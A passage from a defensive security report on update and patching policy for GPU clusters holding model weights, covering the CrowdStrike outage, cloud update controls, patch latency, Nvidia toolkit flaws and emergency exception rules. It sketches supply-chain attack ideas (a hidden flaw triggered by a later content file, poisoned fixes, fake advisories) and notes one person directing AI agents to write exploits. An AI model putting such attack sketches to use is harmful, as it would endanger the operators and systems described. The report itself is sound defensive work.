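Spare hosts can shorten the stops by taking over from those being updated, but the job still has to restart each time. Inference is easier to stage, because each host can answer requests without the others. The operator could update 9,880 inference hosts in 20 batches over five hours while about 95% of them kept working.

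Different software versions on different hosts also cause trouble. Meta (2024) found consistency across a cluster highly important because faults in the deep AI software stack are hard to trace. Meta keeps the contents of a job's container, including the CUDA library, identical on every host. It updates drivers and other lower layers gradually, so neighbouring hosts can briefly run different drivers. Meta had to do a lot of development and testing with its vendors to make this work. A new CUDA version may still require the new driver to be installed on every host first.

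The packages in a job's container can read the weights, and they change on all of the job's hosts at once. The operator can first run a small job, on say 64 hosts, with the old and new containers on the same data and compare the results. But a malicious payload that counts GPUs would still stay inactive in a job this small.

Meta installs updates with what it calls maintenance trains. It takes a small group of servers offline, installs all pending updates, puts the servers back in service and moves on to the next group. Larger groups mean fewer interruptions but more idle servers. The train stops automatically if maintenance or failures use up the spare capacity.

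*PIMS* (Leonhardi, Kalyvianaki and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta aims to roll out a new operating system to its whole fleet of millions of servers in 45 days, and new firmware in 90 days. Meta can run emergency trains for urgent fixes, but its routine schedule is far slower than RAND's seven days.

### The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike, the security company that analyzed the SolarWinds attack, sells a monitoring program called the Falcon sensor. Part of it runs inside the Windows kernel, so a fault there can crash the whole machine. In 2024 the company updated it through two channels:

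- **Sensor versions** contained program code. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind the latest.
- **Content files** contained patterns for recognising attacks. CrowdStrike sent them straight to customers' machines so that it could react quickly to new threats, and regarded them as configuration data, not code.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to sensor version 7.11, released in February. That version could detect new kinds of attack that misuse named pipes, a way for Windows programs to exchange messages. The definition for these detections listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

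The mismatch did no harm for five months. Every pattern had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st place, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases also had a wildcard there.

On 19 July CrowdStrike published a content file with a pattern that compared the 21st input with a particular value. The company's checking program approved the file because it expected 21 inputs. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, which crashed Windows.

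CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but many machines kept crashing every time they started, and staff had to repair them by hand. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. About 99% of the Windows sensors were back online ten days later.

Customers who had held back sensor versions were still affected because their setting didn't apply to content files. Staying one or two versions behind didn't avoid the flaw, because every version since February had it. A customer could have tested version 7.11 for weeks without finding anything wrong, and its test machines would still have received the faulty file at the same time as the rest of its machines.

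If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to even one test machine, it would probably have found the fault. The sensor crashed the next time Windows notified it of a message between programs, so a machine that received the file was almost certain to crash.

The same file could not have crashed a typical GPU cluster, because these clusters run Linux and, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, Linux systems don't use it. But security programs on Linux also run with extensive privileges and often fetch new detection rules automatically. An attacker could create the same kind of two-part failure by hiding a flaw in a program update and sending the trigger in a content file months later. The flaw would pass through every ring because the file that triggers it skips the rings.

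### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike added the missing checks within weeks. Its build tools now compare the number of inputs on both sides, and the sensor checks the length of the list before reading from it. The company also now sends each new set of patterns to test machines first and then through successively larger rings, with a period of observation after each. Customers can choose where and when to install content updates.

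Microsoft announced further changes in 2024 and 2025. It began requiring the security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the effects. It also gave some of them a preview of a system that lets security products run outside the Windows kernel, where a crash is less likely to bring down the whole machine. Another new feature can remotely repair machines that no longer start.

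These measures make a repeat of the accident much less likely. They would do less against an attacker inside a security company, who could choose a payload that causes no visible problems in the early rings. A cluster that holds model weights would be safer if its operator reviewed every content file before sending it through the operator's own rings. The sensor would then recognise new attacks later, but this matters less on hosts that run only approved programs and have no internet connection.

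### Updates that a cloud provider installs

On a rented cluster, the cloud provider updates several layers itself. One is the hypervisor, the program that divides a server into virtual machines and can normally read their memory. Another is the control plane of a managed Kubernetes service, which assigns containers to hosts. Even if the control plane holds no weights, an attacker who controlled it could start a container with administrator rights on any host and read the weights there.

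*The components of the Nitro System*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes how AWS replaces the hypervisor while customers' virtual machines keep running. AWS updates the firmware of its Nitro cards, which handle a server's networking and storage, in a similar way. AWS says it can install security fixes quickly because it doesn't have to interrupt customers. The document describes no way for a customer to schedule or refuse these updates.

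AWS itself stages updates to its Nitro System. Its *Change management for the Nitro System* lists reviews by several people, automated tests, and releases in waves across zones (groups of data centres) and regions, with automatic rollback if anything behaves abnormally. But a training cluster is usually in a single zone, so one wave could reach much of it.

Google and Microsoft can't move a running GPU machine to another host as they do with most ordinary machines. They usually warn the customer before maintenance that requires a GPU machine to stop. Google Cloud gives 90 days' notice of planned maintenance for most of its recent GPU machines, according to its *Manage host events across compute instances*. This maintenance is typically at least 90 days apart. For emergency maintenance, Google Cloud gives seven days' notice if the customer has turned on emergency notifications and a few hours'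 notice otherwise.

Google's customers can start planned maintenance early on machines of their choice. A developer could therefore update 20 test machines as soon as the notice arrives, watch them for several weeks, and then update the rest before the deadline. It should ask Google whether the last machines will get the same software version as the first.

The table gives the limits for several other managed components. GKE and EKS are the managed Kubernetes services of Google and AWS.

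| Component | What the customer can postpone | What goes ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Azure hosts (Microsoft) | Updates that need a restart, typically for 35 days | Urgent updates |
| Azure hosts reserved for one customer (Microsoft) | Updates that need no restart, also for 35 days | All such updates after 35 days |
| GKE control plane (Google Cloud) | Upgrades, for up to 90 days at a time | Most repairs, maintenance of the cluster's database, and critical security fixes if Google decides to override the delay |
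| GKE hosts, in clusters on a release channel (Google Cloud) | Upgrades, until support for their version ends | Upgrades after support ends |
| EKS control plane (AWS) | The move to a new Kubernetes version | AWS's own revisions of the version in use |
| EKS hosts in Auto Mode (AWS) | Replacement, for up to 21 days | Replacement after 21 days |

Customers can postpone upgrades to the EKS control plane, but not indefinitely. According to an answer on AWS re:Post, the company's question forum, each Kubernetes version has a 26-month lifecycle, after which AWS upgrades the control plane automatically.

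In Auto Mode, AWS also chooses the hosts' system image and generally releases a new one every week, according to AWS's *Learn about Amazon EKS Auto Mode Managed instances*. This mode is incompatible with pinning because, on an average day, AWS would replace at least 476 of the example cluster's 10,000 hosts with hosts running images that nobody at the developer had approved.

A GKE customer can block upgrades on 90 of every 92 days, as long as at least 48 hours remain open for maintenance. But the block covers only existing machines. If the customer adds hosts during the block, Google Cloud may give the new hosts a newer version.

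Delays of 35 or 90 days are much longer than the usual seven-day cooldown, so other customers have time to discover a problem. The developer still can't review the update, because it normally gets neither the source code nor the file. It has to rely on the provider's checks and on being warned if someone else notices an attack.

Cloud providers also put agents, small management programs, inside customers' virtual machines. These often run with root privileges, and Azure's Linux agent updates itself by default. Agents are easier to control than the other components because the customer can change the system image that contains them. The developer can turn off automatic updates or leave the agent out, though it may lose functions such as remote password resets.

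### What the developer can do

**Refusing the component.** A managed control plane is the easiest component for the developer to do without. Kubernetes is open source, so the developer can run its own copy and apply the same pins, reviews and rings as for other software. This takes skilled staff, but a company with 10,000 GPU hosts should be able to afford them. The developer can also avoid the hypervisor by renting whole servers without one, which AWS calls bare metal. But these servers still have Nitro cards, and the main card still determines whether the server's firmware is fit to start.

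If a developer is the only customer using a server, the provider can delay updates to it without putting anyone else at risk. The developer's contract should state which updates the delay covers. Microsoft's announcement of Azure's maintenance controls mentions only updates that affect the customer, while its current documentation also includes updates that have no effect. The developer should also ask for a limit on how many of its hosts one wave of updates can reach, and for a definition of the emergencies in which the provider can override the delay. A small customer is unlikely to get these terms.

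The developer can isolate the weights from the provider's storage hardware by encrypting them inside its own virtual machines before writing them to disk. The hypervisor could still read the weights in memory unless the virtual machines use confidential computing, which makes the developer depend on the chip maker's firmware instead. Limits on outgoing data are harder to arrange in a rented cluster, because a poisoned update to the provider's network card could remove any limit that the card enforces. A separate device that the provider cannot update remotely has to enforce the limit.

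**Owning the hardware** stops an attacker from reaching the cluster through poisoned updates from the cloud provider, but the chip and server makers' update channels remain. The developer also has to test and stage firmware itself, and a small team could easily do this worse than AWS. It also loses the benefit of having thousands of other customers' machines updated before its own.

For most clusters, renting whole servers and self-managing the control plane would remove the worst problems at a reasonable cost. This would not be enough for an SL5 cluster, because the draft standard requires an air gap and the provider controls an ordinary cloud server over a network. The developer would have to own the site or persuade a provider to build a disconnected one, as some providers already do for governments.

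## The cost of late patches and the rules for emergency exceptions

Cooldowns, reviews, transfers and staged rollouts all delay updates, and until an update arrives, the hosts keep any flaws it fixes. Patch latency is the time from the release of a security fix to its installation. If the example cluster were air-gapped, an update could spend seven days in cooldown and review, wait up to seven more for the next weekly batch, and take four days to roll out. The total is up to 18 days, while RAND's SL3 allows seven days for a critical fix.

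### How quickly attackers use new flaws

Attackers exploit some flaws before a patch exists (zero-days) and others only after the vendor has published one (n-days). Fast patching helps only against n-days.

The mean time to exploit, a widely quoted figure, is the average time from a patch's release to the first known attack. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives 63 days for 2018, minus one day for 2024 and an estimated minus seven days for 2025. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) concludes that exploitation now routinely begins before a patch is out.

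Patching can still prevent attacks when the mean is negative. The mean covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and zero-days lower it. If attackers used half of those flaws 30 days before the patch and the other half 16 days after it, the mean would also be minus seven days. Installing each patch within two weeks would still have stopped half of the attacks.

The security company Rapid7 (2026) measured the time from a flaw's publication to its entry in the US government's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. In a year, the median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0, and the mean from 61.0 days to 28.5. Flaws are listed only after attackers have exploited them, so the first attacks came even sooner.

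Most flaws never appear in any such count. Google's threat researchers found that attackers had exploited 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or one in 431, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Rapid7 gives 0.8% for 2025, apparently as a share of severe flaws only. The table is based on Google's counts, with the n-days worked out by subtraction:

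| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days | 2.6 | 6.6 |

Zero-days still outnumber n-days, but n-days grew much faster, about two and a half times. An operator that patches slowly is therefore exposed to more attacks than it was a year ago.

### What AI has changed

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. They compare the old version with the new one, work out what the changed lines prevent, and write an input that triggers the flaw on machines without the patch. AI agents can now do much of this work.

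Google's data show faster growth in n-days but not which tools the attackers used. Its researchers say only that it is "possible" that attackers find AI tools more efficient for analysing patches than for discovering zero-days, according to TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026).

A campaign in late August 2026 against PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, provides more direct evidence. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter of the investment firm a16z, describes how one person directed a few hundred AI agents at two flaws disclosed four days earlier. The agents built a test laboratory, wrote the exploits and broke into a first victim in under four hours. The next morning they got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and the security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims. The agents ran on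 a cheap model whose weights anyone can download, so limiting access to the best models would not have prevented the campaign.

Ezra and Zhang also cite CJ Moses, Amazon's security chief, who thinks AI has made it easier to derive an exploit from a patch or an advisory.

Attackers may not need the patch to find an exploit. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found one before the public patch came out, when he knew only roughly what the flaw was about. Open-source projects usually tell a few trusted parties about a flaw in advance so that they can prepare, and that practice becomes riskier if attackers can find an exploit from a rough description that leaks.

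AI also increases the number of patches. Monthly disclosures of software flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Half of the flaws that Google says AI discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. The difference probably reflects where researchers point their AI agents. An AI agent found one such flaw in BeyondTrust's remote support software, and one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure. Five more groups followed within a week.

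According to Help Net Security, researchers disclosed 212 flaws in programs that run or serve AI models, such as vLLM and Ollama, in the first eight months of 2026. Nearly a quarter came from interfaces without a login or from servers that an attacker could trick into sending requests, and some of these could expose model files. Confirmed attacks have so far used only a handful of flaws in AI software.

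### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Researchers found two flaws in it that let an attacker take over a web server without logging in, and the PHP Foundation scheduled the patches for 21 October at 14:00 UTC. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* and Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* describe what happened around that date:

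| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries to exploit the flaws on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' identification numbers circulate online, without technical details |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | One of the companies that found the flaws publishes a video of its exploit by mistake |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
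| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes container images that contain the fix, more than six hours early |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patches |
| Within two hours | Cloudflare counts hundreds of thousands of attempts |

Even an operator that installed the patch immediately would have been exposed for about a day after the first leak. But the attempts to exploit the flaws do not show that anyone broke in. About a third of the requests that Fastly stored from tools named after the flaws were self-labelled as defensive checks. Sophos, a security company, reported a successful attack but withdrew the report on 22 October, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reports that CrowdStrike had seen no successful exploitation by 23 October, because a reliable attack has to fit the target's exact PHP version and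 application. This requirement probably gave many operators a few more days, although a determined attacker could prepare for a particular target.

### Deadlines for US federal agencies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets patch deadlines for civilian agencies of the US government. Its current order, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), dates from 10 June 2026 and cites attackers' use of AI as one reason for faster patching. The deadline depends on four yes-or-no questions:

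- Can the public reach the system from the internet?
- Is the flaw in the catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attack give total control of the system, or only partial control?

The answers set a patching deadline of three, 14 or 60 days, though the least risky flaws can wait until the next scheduled upgrade, according to VPNCentral's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*. In the most urgent cases, agencies must also look for signs that someone broke in before the patch.

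Accounts differ on when the three-day deadline applies. Tenable says a known exploited flaw that gives an attacker total control must be fixed within three days, whether or not the system is publicly exposed. MeriTalk's *CISA Flags Actively Exploited Cisco ISE Flaw With No Workaround* describes the rule as covering publicly exposed systems. For an isolated GPU cluster, the two readings could put the deadline weeks apart.

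CyberScoop reports that agencies have 180 days to meet the new timelines, so their deadline is 7 December 2026. CISA is already setting three-day deadlines for individual flaws. It added the PHP flaws to its catalog on 26 October and required fixes by 29 October.

The order requires agencies to act very quickly on a few flaws and lets them postpone most of the others. It does not bind AI developers, but this design suits them better than RAND's single deadline for every critical fix.

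### Nvidia's container toolkit

Nvidia's Container Toolkit gives containers access to GPUs. It runs as root on the host and makes the driver's files available inside a container when the container starts. Three serious flaws in the toolkit in ten months show how hard it can be to judge an urgent fix.

On 26 September 2024, Nvidia published version 1.16.2 of its Container Toolkit to fix a flaw (CVE-2024-0132) that the security company Wiz had reported on 1 September. The toolkit checked a file path supplied by the container image and used it a moment later. A malicious image could change where the path led between those two steps, and the toolkit would then attach the host's whole file system to the container. The container could only read those files, but it could still send commands to the container runtime through its socket, so an attacker could start a new container with full control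 of the host.

An attacker could exploit the flaw even on the example cluster, which runs only approved images. A poisoned Python package that ran during the build of an approved image could have planted the necessary files in it. The package alone would give the attacker control of one container, but the unpatched toolkit would extend that control to the host.

The September fix was incomplete. In February 2025 Nvidia disclosed a way around it (CVE-2025-23359), which version 1.17.4 fixed. Even an operator that installed the first fix within an hour was exposed for more than four months. Wiz had withheld the technical details to protect users, so operators had no easy way to test whether the fix worked.

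Nvidia had also said that the first flaw did not affect hosts using the Container Device Interface (CDI), a different way of connecting GPUs to containers. Switching to CDI was a sensible interim measure and would probably have protected against the second flaw too. But in July 2025 Nvidia fixed a third flaw (CVE-2025-23266), which let a malicious image make one of the toolkit's helper programs load the attacker's code on the host. In versions before 1.17.5, this flaw affected only hosts that used CDI. An operator that had switched in September 2024 and never reviewed that decision was therefore exposed to the third flaw because of the switch.

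### A model of the delay

A simple model compares the risk from poisoned releases with the risk from late patches:

```
yearly risk = m × S(d) + r × v × G(d)
```

The formula gives the expected number of compromises a year when patches are delayed by d days. The first term is the number of poisoned releases that the operator would meet in a year (m), multiplied by the share still undiscovered after d days (S(d)). The second term is the number of serious flaws that vendors fix in a year (v), multiplied by the share that an attacker can reach on these machines (r) and by the chance that an attacker exploits a reachable flaw between the patch's release and its installation (G(d)). The formula leaves out zero-day attacks that happen before the patch is released, because the delay doesn't affect them.

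S(d) comes from the fifteen poisoned releases in the earlier table. All the other inputs are illustrative:

| Input | Internet-facing service | Isolated example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| m | 0.2 (one every five years) | 0.2 |
| v | 200 | 200 |
| r | 30% | 1% |
| G(d) | 0.1% after 1 day, 0.5% after 7, 1% after 30, 2% after 180 | The same |

| Delay | Risk from poisoned releases | Total, internet-facing | Total, isolated |
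|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 day | 0.093 | 0.153 | 0.095 |
| 7 days | 0.080 | 0.380 | 0.090 |
| 30 days | 0.067 | 0.667 | 0.087 |
| 180 days | 0.027 | 1.227 | 0.067 |

The internet-facing service has the lowest risk with a one-day delay, and a one-week delay more than doubles it. On the isolated cluster, a one-day delay halves the risk, and waiting longer hardly changes it.

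The choice of delay depends most on r. The model multiplies r, v and G(d), so doubling any of them has the same effect, but r differs thirty-fold between these two systems, far more than the others are likely to. With these inputs, the best delay drops from 180 days to one day once an attacker can reach more than three or four of the 200 flaws. The level of risk on the isolated cluster, however, depends mainly on m. Doubling m raises the total at seven days from 0.090 to 0.170, while doubling r raises it only to 0.100.

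A 180-day delay would still be a mistake on the isolated cluster. It would leave about 99 known serious flaws open at any time (200 × 180 ÷ 365), compared with about four after a seven-day delay. All of them become useful to an attacker who gets inside, whether as an insider, through a stolen account or through a poisoned release that an earlier check missed. Suppose such a foothold raises r to 10%:

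| Delay | Total at r = 1% | Total at r = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.095 | 0.113 |
| 7 days | 0.090 | 0.180 |
| 30 days | 0.087 | 0.267 |
| 180 days | 0.067 | 0.427 |

A delay of about a week gives up very little if the isolation holds, and it limits the damage if the isolation fails. The Nvidia flaws are another argument against long delays, because they show that a poisoned package may need an unpatched flaw to reach the host. The model leaves this out because it treats the two risks as separate.

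Briefly delaying a driver or firmware update does little by itself, so the delay is worthwhile only if someone uses it to examine the update.

### Security fixes that skip the cooldown

The model applies one delay to everything, but an operator can install security fixes sooner than other releases. Suppose the 200 serious fixes are among 3,600 releases a year, or one a month for each of 300 packages. If the operator delays the fixes by one day and the rest by seven, the risk is 0.141 for the internet-facing service and 0.083 for the isolated cluster. Both risks are lower than they would be with a single delay of one or seven days.

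Some update tools already exempt security fixes from the cooldown they apply to ordinary updates. When GitHub's advisory database lists a flaw in a package, Dependabot proposes the lowest version that fixes it, however new that version is. Renovate also skips the cooldown for such fixes by default. Pip's cooldown depends only on the upload date, so someone has to override it by hand to install a recent fix.

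Skipping the cooldown doesn't install anything, though. Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier research in which a significant share of Dependabot's security proposals stayed unmerged.

William Woodruff, who used a count of ten attacks to argue for cooldowns, answers the objection about late patches in the same way. He says security updates can take a separate route, so a cooldown need not delay them. Sharma and colleagues are more worried, because cooldowns lengthen the time a project runs on outdated packages. They cite research that systems with outdated dependencies are four times as likely to have security problems. That comparison mostly reflects neglect, however, and a project that is a week behind is very different from one that nobody has updated for two years.

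An attacker who has taken over a package could exploit the separate route by publishing a poisoned version 2.4.2, reporting an invented flaw in version 2.4.1, and hoping that update tools rush the poisoned version to every user. GitHub's staff review advisories before Dependabot acts on them, but vulnerability databases have accepted bad reports. In 2023 the US National Vulnerability Database gave a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 to an old, nearly harmless bug in curl, a data transfer program whose maintainers had never considered the bug a security flaw.

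An invented advisory would also lead more people to examine the release than almost any other, because security companies and attackers read the patches for newly announced flaws. A fake advisory is therefore a poor way to deliver a backdoor that has to stay hidden for months, but it could work for a thief who needs only an hour to collect passwords.

Attackers could poison a real fix instead of faking an advisory. The advisory would then be genuine, so reviewing it would not reveal the attack. Ultralytics accidentally published a poisoned fix in 2024, when it released a repaired version through the same compromised pipeline.

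In the model's worst case, attackers disguise every poisoned release as a security fix. An operator whose fixes wait one day would then face the same risk as one with a general one-day cooldown, which is 0.153 and 0.095 in the two examples. With no wait for fixes, both figures would rise to at least 0.2. The operator should therefore keep a short wait for fixes, let only the exact version named in the advisory skip the longer one, and check that someone other than the package's publisher has confirmed the flaw.

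### An exception procedure

An emergency exception is an approved, recorded departure from the normal delay or checks in order to install an urgent fix. The operator has to write the rules in advance, because people in a hurry will otherwise invent them. This timetable for the example cluster assumes a flaw like the first one in Nvidia's toolkit, and its times are illustrative:

| Time after the advisory | Step |
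|---|---|
| 2 hours | The security engineer on duty declares the exception |
| 4 hours | Staff switch off the exposed feature |
| 1 day | An engineer prepares a minimal fix, and two others review the difference |
| 30 hours | Two people approve one digest |
| 2 to 4 days | The fix goes through the rollout rings, with waits of hours instead of days |
| 14 days | The exception expires, and the full check must be complete |

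One named role should be able to declare an emergency exception at any hour, and that role should not belong to the engineer who wants the update. The declaration has to explain how an attacker could reach the flaw on this cluster. A high severity score is not enough, since a flaw in an unused web interface can score 9.8 without putting the cluster at risk.

Switching off the affected feature is often the fastest protection, and it brings in no new code from the vendor. For the toolkit, the operator could have switched to CDI or accepted no new images for a few days. After the first PHP patches, PHP's developers found another unlikely route to an attack and advised users to turn off one upload setting until the next regular release. CISA told organisations that could not patch immediately to take their PHP systems offline, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP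 exploits observed*. An AI developer can rarely take a whole training cluster offline, but it can suspend one service.

A new version often contains the repair together with months of other changes. The operator can instead backport the repair, which means applying only that change to the version already in use, as Linux distributions routinely do. If the repair is 50 lines long and the whole release changes 2,000, a reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour needs 15 minutes instead of ten hours. However, the operator then has to build and maintain the patched version itself, and it can get the repair wrong. Closed software can't be backported this way, so the operator must install the vendor's version.

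Two reviewers should check the changes in the update. One should look for malicious code, and the other should try to get around the fix, because a first fix can leave a way around it, as Nvidia's did. If an exploit is available, the team can run it against a test host before and after the update.

**Approval by two people.** An emergency can justify a shorter wait, but the fix still needs the two signatures that the internal repository requires, and neither signer should have prepared it. LiteLLM had loosened its own approval rule to speed up bug fixes in the week of the October attack.

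An emergency exception should cover one update, identified by its digest, on a named group of hosts, and should expire on a fixed date. Expiry should block further installations and refer the matter to a senior manager, but leave the patch in place, because removing it would reopen the flaw. Before that date, staff should finish the steps they skipped, including the rebuild and the rest of the review. They should also search the logs for signs of an attack before the patch was installed, check whether anyone has found a way around the fix, and reverse any interim measures that are no longer needed. An expiry date on the CDI workaround would have made someone review it before the third flaw appeared.

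### Urgent fixes behind an air gap

An air-gapped site can change a setting within minutes, since the staff inside only need to hear about the flaw. New software has to come in as an extra batch, with the same signed list, scanning and two-person handling as the weekly one. If preparing and carrying a small batch takes six hours, the site comfortably meets a three-day deadline. The operator should rehearse these extra batches, because a procedure that people have only run on a weekly schedule tends to fail the first time someone needs it at night.

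Many flaws don't justify carrying a patch into an isolated network. For example, attackers on the internet can't reach a flaw in a program that listens for internet connections if the network is isolated. Flaws in the software that processes users' requests are much more urgent, because hostile text or images can reach it even through data diodes. The operator of an inference facility with fixed software, like the one RAND proposes, could prepare and test a complete replacement system outside the facility, and stop answering requests if a serious flaw in the request-processing software appears before the replacement is ready.

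### Attacks during an emergency

The poisoned version of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC on 21 October 2026, less than two and a half hours before the PHP patches, while security teams around the world were taking websites offline or waiting for the fix. Ondřej Vlček, a founder of the security startup Aisle, told Lupa.cz that the best time to attack is when people are busy with a crisis, and called the PHP emergency a perfect example.

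The attacker first touched LiteLLM's release pipeline the morning after news of the PHP flaws leaked. Nobody has shown that the attacker chose the day because of the leak, and the looser approval rule that week explains the timing at least as well.

An operator handling one urgent fix should freeze all other updates until the fix is finished. The exception then covers a single file, and the reviewers don't have to examine a routine LiteLLM release at the same time.
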